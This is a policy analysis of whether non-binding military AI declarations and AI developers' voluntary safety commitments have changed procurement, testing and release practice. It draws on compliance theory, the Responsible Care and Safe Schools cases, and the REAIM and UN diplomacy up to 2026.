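# Effects of non-binding declarations and voluntary commitments on military AI and on developers' safety practice

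## What the declarations and commitments are

Since 2023, governments have issued several declarations on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence, and the companies that train the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test and safeguard them in certain ways. The declarations cover uses ranging from autonomous weapons to payroll software. The companies' promises mostly concern a narrower set of dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. No court can enforce any of these texts as a treaty or a statute, and states and companies face no legal penalty under them for breaking their promises. The question for this report is whether they have still changed what militaries buy and test, or what developers test and release.

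### Soft law and its neighbours

Lawyers use the term soft law for written rules or promises that aim to guide conduct but create no legally binding duty. A political declaration is soft law between states. It sets out how they intend to act, and states endorse it publicly but do not ratify it. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government or to the public. Its text sets no penalty for breaking it.

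Unlike a non-binding declaration, a treaty creates duties under international law for the states that join it, and a state that breaches one must end the breach and make reparation to the others. A legislature can pass a statute without the agreement of those it binds, and regulators and courts apply it. A contract rests on agreement, as a voluntary commitment does, but a court can award damages to a party harmed by a breach. Identical wording can have different legal force in different documents. If a defence ministry copies a sentence about testing from a declaration into a purchase contract, the supplier has a legal duty to test, but the declaration remains unenforceable.

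Soft law also repeats hard law. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, stress that the American-led declaration adds nothing to the legal obligations of the states that endorse it. (Both worked at the Pentagon, and Steene helped to develop the text.) Endorsing states do pledge to keep military AI within international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, but that law already bound them. Similarly, a company that publicly promises a safety test and skips it may violate a statute against misleading consumers or investors. In both cases the legal duty comes from the older law, and a state that honours its pledge on humanitarian law may only be doing what treaty or custom already required.

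Officials have often presented these texts as a step toward firmer measures. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the companies' promises an "important bridge to government action". President Biden's executive order on AI built on the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The accord that Trump signed with six technology executives in September 2026 is also voluntary. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its one sentence on legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

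### The main instruments

The United States announced its Political Declaration in February 2023 at a summit in The Hague, the first of three on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits, and each summit has ended with a document for states to endorse. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares support for the three documents.

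Of the latest texts in the two military series, the American one is worded more demandingly. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023, AGORA archive copy) lists ten measures that states "should" take and six things that they "will" do, beginning with putting the ten measures into effect. In REAIM (2026), the document from the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders", including themselves, to act, and many of the verbs that follow are like "promote", "consider" and "encourage". Its contents are more specific than this wording suggests, and include testing requirements in procurement, audit trails, and a national focal point such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer.

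Seven AI developers made the first set of company promises to the White House in July 2023. These included security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and digital watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated images (O'Brien and Miller). The G7 governments issued a code of conduct that October, and in Seoul in May 2024 companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks.

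Membership of these instruments changes, so any count needs a date. The Political Declaration had 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023 and 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The A Coruña document had 35 endorsing states at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, and 45 on the official list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

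| Date | Instrument | Who signed | What they promised | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Military** | | | | |
| Feb. 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | More than 50 states by RSIS's count, the US and China among them | To work towards responsible military use of AI, with national policies for it | None |
| Feb. 2023; endorsements from Nov. 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | 54 states by March 2024, led by the US | Ten measures, among them legal reviews, senior oversight, training and testing | No monitor; each state releases "appropriate information" |
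| Sept. 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | More than 60 states by RSIS's count, with the US and without China | Principles on international law, human responsibility and risk assessment | None |
| Feb. 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | 45 states on the list of Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, without the US or China | Steps to put the earlier principles into procurement, testing and command | None; states may share information if they choose |
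| **Developers** | | | | |
| July 2023 to July 2024 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven companies, then eight more, then Apple | Security testing, vulnerability reporting, watermarking, public reports of flaws | No outside monitor; companies report on themselves |
| Oct. 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 governments issued it; companies follow it by choice | Eleven actions, including risk assessment before and after release | None at first; a voluntary OECD reporting scheme since 2025 |
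| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first, 20 later | To publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks they cannot keep below set limits | No outside monitor; companies publish their own accounts |
| Sept. 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, with President Trump | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor that each company hires |

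The sources disagree on whether China endorsed the 2023 document. Dawn's report does not list China among the endorsers at either earlier summit, whereas RSIS says China endorsed the 2023 document and declined to endorse the 2024 one. RSIS is probably right, because Dawn conflates the two summits and calls both documents a "blueprint", a title that only the 2024 document had.

None of the eight instruments provides for an inspector who can demand records. The Accord comes closest because it provides for an outside auditor. Its signatories later agreed to hire one by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text establishes neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method.

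### From text to practice

A promise matters only if the ministry or company turns it into an internal rule. That rule then has to reach someone who buys, tests or releases AI systems, and that person has to act differently because of it.

At a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, the internal rule is usually a safety framework. This is a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The central part of a framework is its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first one to September of that year and lists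 twelve. When the company releases a model, it publishes a system card, called a model card at some companies, which reports the tests, the risks and the safeguards.

Armed forces have an older procedure called the weapons review, a formal check that a weapon is lawful and meets the state's own policy before anyone develops or fields it. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to carry out the legal part of the review, while the policy part is up to each state.

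In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before fielding, with specified exceptions. The rule therefore reaches the people who decide, and Steene and Jenks give these reviews as an example of the senior oversight that the Political Declaration calls for. But the Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, a month before the Declaration existed. Steene and Jenks likewise trace the measure on unintended bias to one of the department's existing ethical principles. For the United States, then, the international promise was copied from the internal rule. Any effect of the Declaration should show up in other endorsing states, or perhaps in a later American reluctance to drop the rule. The same problem of timing applies to the earliest safety frameworks,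 since Anthropic published its own in September 2023, eight months before companies in Seoul promised to write them.

A declaration or commitment can fail at the outset because nobody writes the internal rule needed to carry it out. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares developers' internal governance, lists "No safety framework publicly found" for some companies. A company may keep rules that it does not publish, but then nobody outside can hold it to them. A ministry can fail in the same way, by endorsing a declaration without changing its manuals.

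I suspect most readers of these texts would say that, more often, the rule exists but leaves room for interpretation. Six of the Political Declaration's ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks offer a fair defence of this wording, which is that testing should be stricter where failure would do more harm, and a payroll program does not need the trials that a missile needs. But the wording also lets each state decide for itself how much testing is enough. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made the same complaint about the Accord, saying that it lets companies "define what counts as safety" (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026).

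A rule can also exist without reaching the person who decides. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that under Anthropic's policy as of November 2025, which the company later rewrote, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, which the company's leadership then had to accept. In a defence ministry, the gap tends to be between the office that writes principles and the office that buys. A contracting officer holds a supplier to the terms of the contract, and the supplier has little reason to pay for tests that the contract omits. The procurement paragraph in the A Coruña document therefore matters more than its mild wording suggests.

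Finally, the rule may reach the right person and change nothing, either because a commander or chief executive under pressure overrides it or because the person would have done the same without it. A programme manager who had already budgeted for the tests still complies, because compliance means doing what one promised, whatever the cause. An effect is the difference between what someone did and what they would have done without the promise.

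Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The test results reached the people in charge of release, but it is unclear whether the companies' frameworks led them to add the safeguards. A company with no framework could have made the same decision for fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or the harm itself.

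### Why the two families belong together

Some of the companies that made voluntary commitments also supply the military. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which signed the Accord a year later. Palantir and Scale AI, two established military suppliers, were among the eight companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023. Palantir's executives attended the Accord's signing but did not sign, and neither did the heads of Microsoft and AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

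When a military buys a general-purpose model, its own testing builds on the developer's. The developer's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, can also restrict how soldiers use the product. A company's promise may therefore change military practice even in a country that has endorsed no declaration, and a large military customer may push a company to loosen its promise. The states at A Coruña offered little on this point, agreeing to engage further with their national industries and to "raise awareness" of the REAIM principles.

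Neither the military declarations nor the developers' commitments carry penalties, so if a signatory keeps its word, something else must explain it. There is much more public evidence about developers than about armed forces. Developers release models publicly on a known date, usually with a system card, while armed forces keep most of their test results and many of their purchases secret. When there is no public evidence that a military declaration had an effect, it may have failed, or its effects may have been kept secret.

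## How to tell an effect from compliance

An outsider can check compliance by comparing a promise with what the signer does. An effect is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what the signer would have done without the promise.

### Why a good record can mean little

In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law and politics found that states kept most of their treaties despite little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement mattered much less than people had thought. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding but disputed that conclusion in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* States choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend much effort negotiating terms they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the treaties required little.

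In their analogy, a school board member who favours cutting music budgets attends concerts and counts the wrong notes. She finds that orchestras with three-quarters fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But those orchestras may have switched to easier music.

To compare treaties fairly, an analyst needs some measure of how hard the music is. Downs and colleagues propose "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. As a stand-in for that unobservable baseline they suggest either the situation at signing or a projection of the trend before it. By this standard the first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms was shallow. It froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and the Soviet Union could finish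 those it had under construction. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer looks shallow too, since most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. (That example is weaker than it seems, because a company that expects a treaty may cut early on account of it.)

They also explain why demanding treaties should need more enforcement. In their model, two states with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to lower them. Either can gain for a while by cheating, but the other then raises its own tariffs for a set number of periods as punishment. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, and even a threat to raise tariffs for ever sustains a cut of only about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they imply that soft law, which carries no penalty, should hold mainly where signers have little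 to gain by breaking it.

Some arms treaties were deep but had little enforcement. Under START, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut the warheads it covered by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count this as an exception because the Soviet political system was collapsing, which makes its earlier behaviour a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaty. That doubt is fair, but a sceptic could raise a similar one about almost any success. Compliance figures prove little, for the reasons Downs and colleagues give, but a particular unenforced promise may still have had an effect.

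### How a promise could work without a penalty

The scholars they criticised thought that most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or sudden economic and social change, and that the other parties deal with them by talking. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two leading figures in the group, wrote that "persuasion and argument are the principal motors of this process." The group also valued transparency, because a government that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating.

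Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, sort explanations of compliance into two kinds of reasoning. A signer may weigh the consequences of breaking its word, which can include a damaged reputation even where there is no fine. Or it may do what it considers appropriate for a state or company of its kind, in which case a shared standard can change its behavior without changing what it stands to gain or lose.

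King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how a voluntary code could change firms' conduct within an industry. Executives can embarrass a laggard in a closed meeting. A code can widen what managers regard as their responsibility, for instance from the plant to the whole life of the products made there. Firms that meet regularly can copy one another's methods. But a poor performer may join to hide its record, since outsiders find it harder to tell firms apart once they have all formally adopted the same code.

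If any of these routes works, signers will behave differently than they otherwise would have. Describing the routes does not show that this has happened, so the reply to Downs and colleagues still needs evidence of that difference.

### Separating the effect from selection

The obvious comparison is between those who signed and those who did not. It goes wrong when those who already behave as the promise asks are the ones who sign, which is called selection. In words, the gap between signers and non-signers equals the effect on signers plus the gap that would have existed anyway. In symbols:

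S₁ − N = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₀ − N)

Here S₁ is the share of signers that test their systems after promising to, N is the share of non-signers that test, and S₀ is the share of signers that would have tested without the promise. An analyst with good records can calculate S₁ and N but has to estimate S₀, which nobody can observe.

The following numbers are invented.

| | Tested before the promise | Tested after the promise | Change |
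|---|---|---|---|
| 10 signers | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| 10 non-signers | 3 | 3 | 0 |

After the promise, 80 per cent of signers test and 30 per cent of non-signers do, a raw gap of 50 percentage points. A press release could truthfully report both the gap and the 80 per cent compliance rate, but 40 points of the gap existed before anyone signed and are due to selection. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change among non-signers (0 points) from the change among signers (10 points), which gives an estimated effect of 10 points. With groups this small, the whole effect comes from one company, which may have had its own reasons to start testing.

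The estimate's main assumption is that, without the promise, the share of companies that test would have changed by as much among signers as it did among non-signers. This would be false if, for example, a new law applied only to the kind of company that tends to sign. The analyst must also measure both groups in the same way throughout.

Spillover to non-signers also distorts the comparison. Suppose the promise makes customers expect testing, and one non-signer starts to test in response. The number of non-signers that test rises from 3 to 4, and the estimate falls to zero even though the promise has changed the conduct of two companies. Spillover can also inflate the estimate, if non-signers test less because the signers' promise has taken public pressure off the whole industry.

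Preparation before signing can also bias the result, in this case downwards. Suppose 2 of the 7 signers that tested beforehand had started only because they knew they were about to sign. The true starting point was then 5, and the promise raised testing by 30 points. The method still gives 10, because its starting point includes the 2 companies that were preparing to sign. A company that delays a test to announce it with the promise would bias the result upwards.

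### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a real case with far better data. Public opinion of the industry had sunk in the 1980s, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, started Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required steady reductions in waste but set no target level. Companies assessed their own progress, no third party had to check it, and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

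King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports that federal law requires from both members and non-members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for differences in size and type of production. The reports began before the programme, so King and Lenox could compare the change in emissions among members with the change among non-members.

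Unlike in the invented example, firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Membership was also more likely among larger and better-known firms. Simply comparing members' emissions with non-members' would therefore have made the programme look worse than it was.

Members also did worse in the comparison over time. After 1990 the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. That 9-point difference is the main estimate for whole firms, and three other versions put it between 7 and 11 points, always against the members. Members also did worse in a set of estimates that covered only progress relative to similar facilities from 1990 on, but the difference lost statistical significance once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. They treat the claim that members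 improved more slowly as weakly supported, and are more confident that the programme did not make them improve faster.

Over the same ten years, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Someone who saw only the industry-wide figure could easily have credited Responsible Care with the reduction.

King and Lenox also suggest a more favourable explanation. The programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to firms outside it, and so pushed those firms to improve. The study's design cannot distinguish this spillover from an outright failure among members. The emissions data also leave out other parts of the codes, such as emergency preparation.

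In 2002 the industry said it had replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security scheme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later summarised this research in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, saying that the programmes that work tend to be backed by pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

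### The Safe Schools Declaration

The closest military parallel with published numbers is the Safe Schools Declaration, a political declaration led by Argentina and Norway that states began to endorse in May 2015. Endorsing states promise to protect education in war and to use guidelines against turning schools into barracks, firing positions or storage sites. The Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack (GCPEA), which campaigns for the declaration, counted 121 endorsements by May 2025 (*Protecting Education in Conflict*, 2025).

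GCPEA's *Practical Impact of the Safe Schools Declaration* (2022) covers 13 states that endorsed the declaration in 2015 or 2016 and had at least one reported case of military use in the following years. Reported cases there fell from at least 180 in 2015 to about 70 in 2020. Reports fell in five states, stayed about level in two, rose in two, and were too few in the other four to show a trend.

There is no proper comparison group. In a GCPEA news item, the coalition compares the fall with a rise of a third worldwide, but that figure combines military use with attacks on education. The number of occupied schools also depends on where the fighting is, so it can fall when a front line moves. In 2020, the pandemic closed schools in much of the world, which may have changed both how soldiers used the buildings and who was there to report it.

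The later figures are just as hard to interpret. GCPEA's *Restrict Military Use of Education Institutions* gives more than 1,910 reports in at least 25 countries for 2024 and 2025, nearly double the number for the previous two years. The increase does not show that the declaration failed, because about 1,200 of the schools were in Ethiopia alone, according to the news site Common Dreams.

Orders to particular forces are more persuasive than the totals. After the Central African Republic endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration, the UN peacekeeping mission there issued a directive that copied much of the guidelines. Peacekeepers then left schools they had occupied, and once turned down a school offered to them as quarters. In 2017 Sudan sent all its divisions an order against military use of schools, and the next year the UN verified that Sudanese forces had left at least three. In both countries,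 the troops' departure can be traced to an order and the order to the text, although this evidence too comes from GCPEA, which has an incentive to report successes.

### Four checks

Few promises about AI can be checked against anything like ten years of emissions reports, so judging their effects requires rougher questions. Four are useful. Did the practice begin after the promise? Does it differ from what non-signers do? Did the signer give something up to adopt it? Did it change when the signer withdrew the promise?

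Timing is the easiest evidence to check, and it is most useful for ruling out an effect. The Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons date from 2012, so the 2023 Declaration cannot have created them. But an earlier practice can still be an effect of a promise if the state adopted it in preparation for endorsing. Denmark published a military manual calling for restraint in the use of schools in September 2016, eight months before it endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration. It may have written that passage because it planned to endorse, or endorsed because it already agreed. A practice that starts after the promise may have a different cause, such as an accident, a new law or a new model capability worth testing for.

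Comparing signers with non-signers helps rule out causes that affect everyone, such as better testing tools. However, signers may have been more likely to act as promised anyway, and the commitments may also influence non-signers. Most leading American AI developers signed the White House commitments, so the companies left for comparison tend to be smaller or foreign and differ in many other ways.

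If keeping a promise means delaying a release or losing a contract, the promise required at least something of its signer, which is the point Downs and colleagues wanted to establish. The sacrifice doesn't show why the signer made it, and the signer may overstate what it gave up. A promise can also have an effect without any sacrifice. For example, it may bring rival companies together at an industry meeting, where one copies a better test from another and saves money by using it.

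Withdrawal from a commitment comes closest to an experiment, because the signer stays the same and only the promise changes. If the practice stops too, the promise was probably sustaining it. Responsible Care allows a similar check because some firms joined late or left early, and King and Lenox found no significant change in those firms' performance when they joined or left. But signers choose when to withdraw. A company under pressure from competitors may decide to drop a safeguard and then rewrite the promise to match, so that the decision causes the withdrawal. If the practice continues, the promise may never have mattered, or it may have worked so well that staff now test out of habit.

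### What outsiders can see

All four checks require facts that armed forces often keep secret. King and Lenox relied on public reports from one of the most closely measured industries, and they remark that a study like theirs would therefore be almost impossible in many others. No comparable public register covers military testing of AI, so an analyst may be unable to tell whether a ministry began testing before or after it endorsed a declaration, or whether it tests at all.

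Secrecy hides breaches as well as good conduct. Japan broke the naval arms limits of the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly and often in secret, and the United States failed to detect most of the violations, according to a study that Downs and colleagues cite. The battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier than Japan had announced. Skipping a trial of a targeting program would be easier to hide, because it leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. War also hides attacks from the school figures. Human Rights Watch's *Global Surge in Attacks on Education Continues Rising More Than 40 Percent* (2026) quotes the lead researcher of the latest count as saying that information blackouts leave many attacks unreported.

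Developers publish much more, but a score based on their documents measures what they disclose as well as what they do. In another invented case, 7 of 10 companies test their models both before and after a promise, but only 4 publish the results beforehand and all 7 do afterwards. Someone scoring public documents would see testing rise from 40 to 70 per cent, although no company did any more testing. If the promise was to publish, the rise is a real effect on publication, but it is not evidence of more testing.

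The bias can also go the other way. King and Lenox warn that members of Responsible Care may have looked dirtier than non-members partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. A developer that looks hard for flaws and publishes them can also appear less safe than one that does neither. The study that scored companies on the White House commitments used public disclosures, so a low score may mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise and published no evidence.

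## From military declarations to national policy

How much a ministry has to write into national policy after endorsing a declaration depends on how definite its text is. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is much more definite in some places than in others.

### What the Political Declaration asks for

The ten measures carry the letters A to J. Here they are by subject.

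| Subject | What states "should" do | What someone could check | What each state decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption (A) | Have their armed forces adopt the principles | Whether a military AI policy exists | What the policy contains |
| Legal review (B) | Take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" | Whether a review procedure exists | Whether to use reviews at all |
| Senior oversight (C) | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Whether a rule names the official and the stage of approval | Which systems count as high-consequence |
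| Bias and care (D, E) | Minimise unintended bias and exercise appropriate care | Very little | Almost everything |
| Documentation (F) | Keep data, design and methods open to audit by their own defence staff | Whether the records exist | How thorough an audit is |
| Training (G) | Train the people who use or approve a system | Whether a course exists and who must take it | How much understanding is sufficient |
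| Uses and testing (H, I) | Give each system well-defined uses and test it within them throughout its life | Whether contracts and test plans list the uses | How rigorous the tests are |
| Safeguards (J) | Limit the harm from failures | Whether staff can switch the system off | Which safeguards are appropriate |

Someone with access to a ministry's files could check whether it has carried out several of the Declaration's measures, including whether a rule names the senior official who must approve a high-consequence system, whether a training course exists, and whether permitted uses are listed. Legal review looks equally concrete, but the Declaration introduces it with "such as", which makes it only an example of a step a state could take. In their commentary, Steene and Jenks name training on the law of war and channels for reporting violations as other steps that could qualify. A state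 could therefore keep to the Declaration without reviewing the legality of any AI system, although many endorsing states have a treaty duty to review new weapons anyway.

Measure F covers audits by a state's own defence personnel and, as Steene and Jenks make clear, gives nobody else a right to see the records. Separately from the ten measures, each endorsing state also undertakes to "release appropriate information" on how it is implementing them. This is the promise outsiders can check most easily, because a ministry that has published nothing can hardly claim to have kept it, however loosely it interprets "appropriate".

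The declaration's wording became softer between its launch in February 2023 and the final text that November. The February version, quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, said states should design military AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. The November text listed that ability as one example of an "appropriate" safeguard. It also dropped a line about applying the practices to exports of military AI, which matters because most countries expect to buy such systems abroad. Washington had issued the February text on its own and wanted other governments to endorse the later one, so it may have made the changes to win their support, though they may also have been ordinary redrafting.

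### How much it asked of the United States

The American precedents go beyond the weapons reviews and the principle on bias. Steene and Jenks point to the Pentagon's existing directive on the law of war for legal compliance, and to its 2022 plan for responsible AI for "appropriate care". The plan defines such care as considering risks from the outset while "enabling AI development at the pace the Department needs". The Pentagon's five ethical principles of 2020, adopted during Trump's first term, already called for well-defined uses, testing across a system's life, auditable data and documentation, and a way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Measures F, H, I and J repeat much of the principles' wording.

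The commitments that follow the ten measures were newer. The United States said it would publish information on implementation, keep meeting the other endorsing states and promote the measures abroad. These would take officials' time and some diplomatic effort, and the meetings stopped in 2025.

### From launch to standstill

At the declaration's launch on 16 February 2023, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, invited "all states to join us in implementing international norms", according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). Once the final text was ready, endorsements rose quickly, from 32 on 1 November to 45 on 13 November, when Wang noted in the South China Morning Post that China was absent. By October 2024, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks put the total at close to 60 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

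The Declaration's main working meeting took place near Washington in March 2024. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that 46 of the 54 endorsing states attended, along with 14 observer countries. They divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups:

- Assurance, under the United States and Bahrain, took defined uses, testing and safeguards.
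- Accountability, under Canada and Portugal, took training, documentation and appropriate care.
- Oversight, under Austria, took legal review, senior officials and unintended bias.

(The tenth measure is the general one, that armed forces should adopt the rest.)

Madeline Mortelmans, then an acting assistant secretary of defense, told Breaking Defense that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The agenda gave her claim some support. A Pentagon official took delegates through an online toolkit for putting ethical principles into practice, which other ministries could copy for free. This is one of the routes to influence that King and Lenox describe. The working groups were to continue for a year and present their results at a second conference in 2025.

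According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the process stopped when the American administration changed that year. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, likewise describe the Declaration's training and advice for other states as work "previously done". Neither article mentions a formal American withdrawal, so the United States seems to remain an endorsing state that no longer runs the process it created. The articles also don't name any standard, template or report from the working groups. UN Web TV lists a side event at which officials were to present the Declaration's "expert-level exchanges" and other joint work, but these are activities rather than results. There may be unpublished results, since the American officials in charge valued the process partly because governments could talk in private.

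The halt is a poor test of whether the Declaration sustained American practice, because that practice rests on older domestic rules. It is better evidence about the other endorsing states. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal could have kept the working groups going without the United States, but apparently did not, since Horowitz and Kahn propose that the REAIM summits take over some of the work.

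### Who signed the REAIM documents and who stayed out

The REAIM summits began with an undemanding text, the 2023 Call to Action. It committed its signatories to use military AI in line with "international legal obligations" and without undermining international security, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. Support grew from more than 50 states to more than 60 for the 2024 Blueprint for Action, then fell to 35 of the 85 states that attended the A Coruña summit. Late endorsements raised the A Coruña total to 40 by 26 February 2026 and 45 by July, so delay accounted for part of the initial shortfall.

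Of the 45 states on the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 24 belong to NATO. The eight NATO members missing from it are the United States, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. All of these except the United States and Montenegro had co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI two months before the summit, so they are unlikely to have objected to the subject. A Reuters report carried by Dawn cites delegates who said that tension between Washington and Europe made some countries wary of signing anything jointly. That could explain the absence of the Baltic states and Poland, which depend heavily on American protection, but this is a guess about their motives.

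The text may also have discouraged states from signing. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the summit, told Reuters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear being bound by them when their adversaries are not. If they were right, the drop in signatures is what Downs and colleagues would expect from a more demanding promise. But the text became more specific in the same period that the United States stepped back and the UN opened its own forum, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

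The Pathways to Action is the more concrete text, but RSIS finds that it includes only two of the five core recommendations from the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body with a two-year mandate from the Dutch government. It omits the three hardest proposals: a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts and a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

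*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), an account of five regional consultations held in 2025, reports that states gave quite different reasons for declining the earlier documents. The nuclear passage in the 2024 Blueprint lost support for opposite reasons. Several Latin American and Caribbean states, whose region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, feared that any mention of nuclear weapons would help to legitimise them. China, according to Just Security, objected mainly to the language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use them.

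Many of the obstacles to signing were more mundane. Some states saw the Blueprint only when they arrived at the summit, and others needed clearance from several ministries or had none clearly in charge of military AI. Many wanted the UN to handle the issue. Afina also found that many states that had refused the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that a government rejects the principles. The list of signatories is also weak evidence of which governments have acted on them.

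### The votes at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly. The United States backed their first resolution in 2024 but voted against the second in October 2025, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Just Security). The full Assembly adopted the second resolution that December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it.

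The resolution arranged only a three-day exchange of views, so the United States evidently objected to the UN as a forum and to where the talks might lead. Its vote broke no rule about testing or legal review, but it is harder to reconcile with the undertaking in the Political Declaration to promote the measures "in other fora on related subjects".

A separate resolution on lethal autonomous weapons passed in the same month by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the previous resolution in 2024, voted against this one, as did Israel, which had abstained in 2024. Bruun and colleagues think the change of American administration is one likely cause, along with wider tensions and objections to particular wording.

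The exchange on military AI took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to Klare (2026), it was the first such gathering under UN auspices, and the United States stayed away. Companies, academics and campaign groups could take part as well as states. The UN's disarmament office is to send a factual summary to the General Assembly's disarmament committee at its autumn session (UNODA, 2026). States can decide there whether to continue the exchange. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, describes a chance to merge the scattered talks into one permanent forum, but says this will probably be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to write rules together.

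### National policies before and after endorsement

Only 31 member states answered the UN Secretary-General's first request for views on military AI, compared with 73 that had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that national positions on autonomous weapons are better developed than those on military AI.

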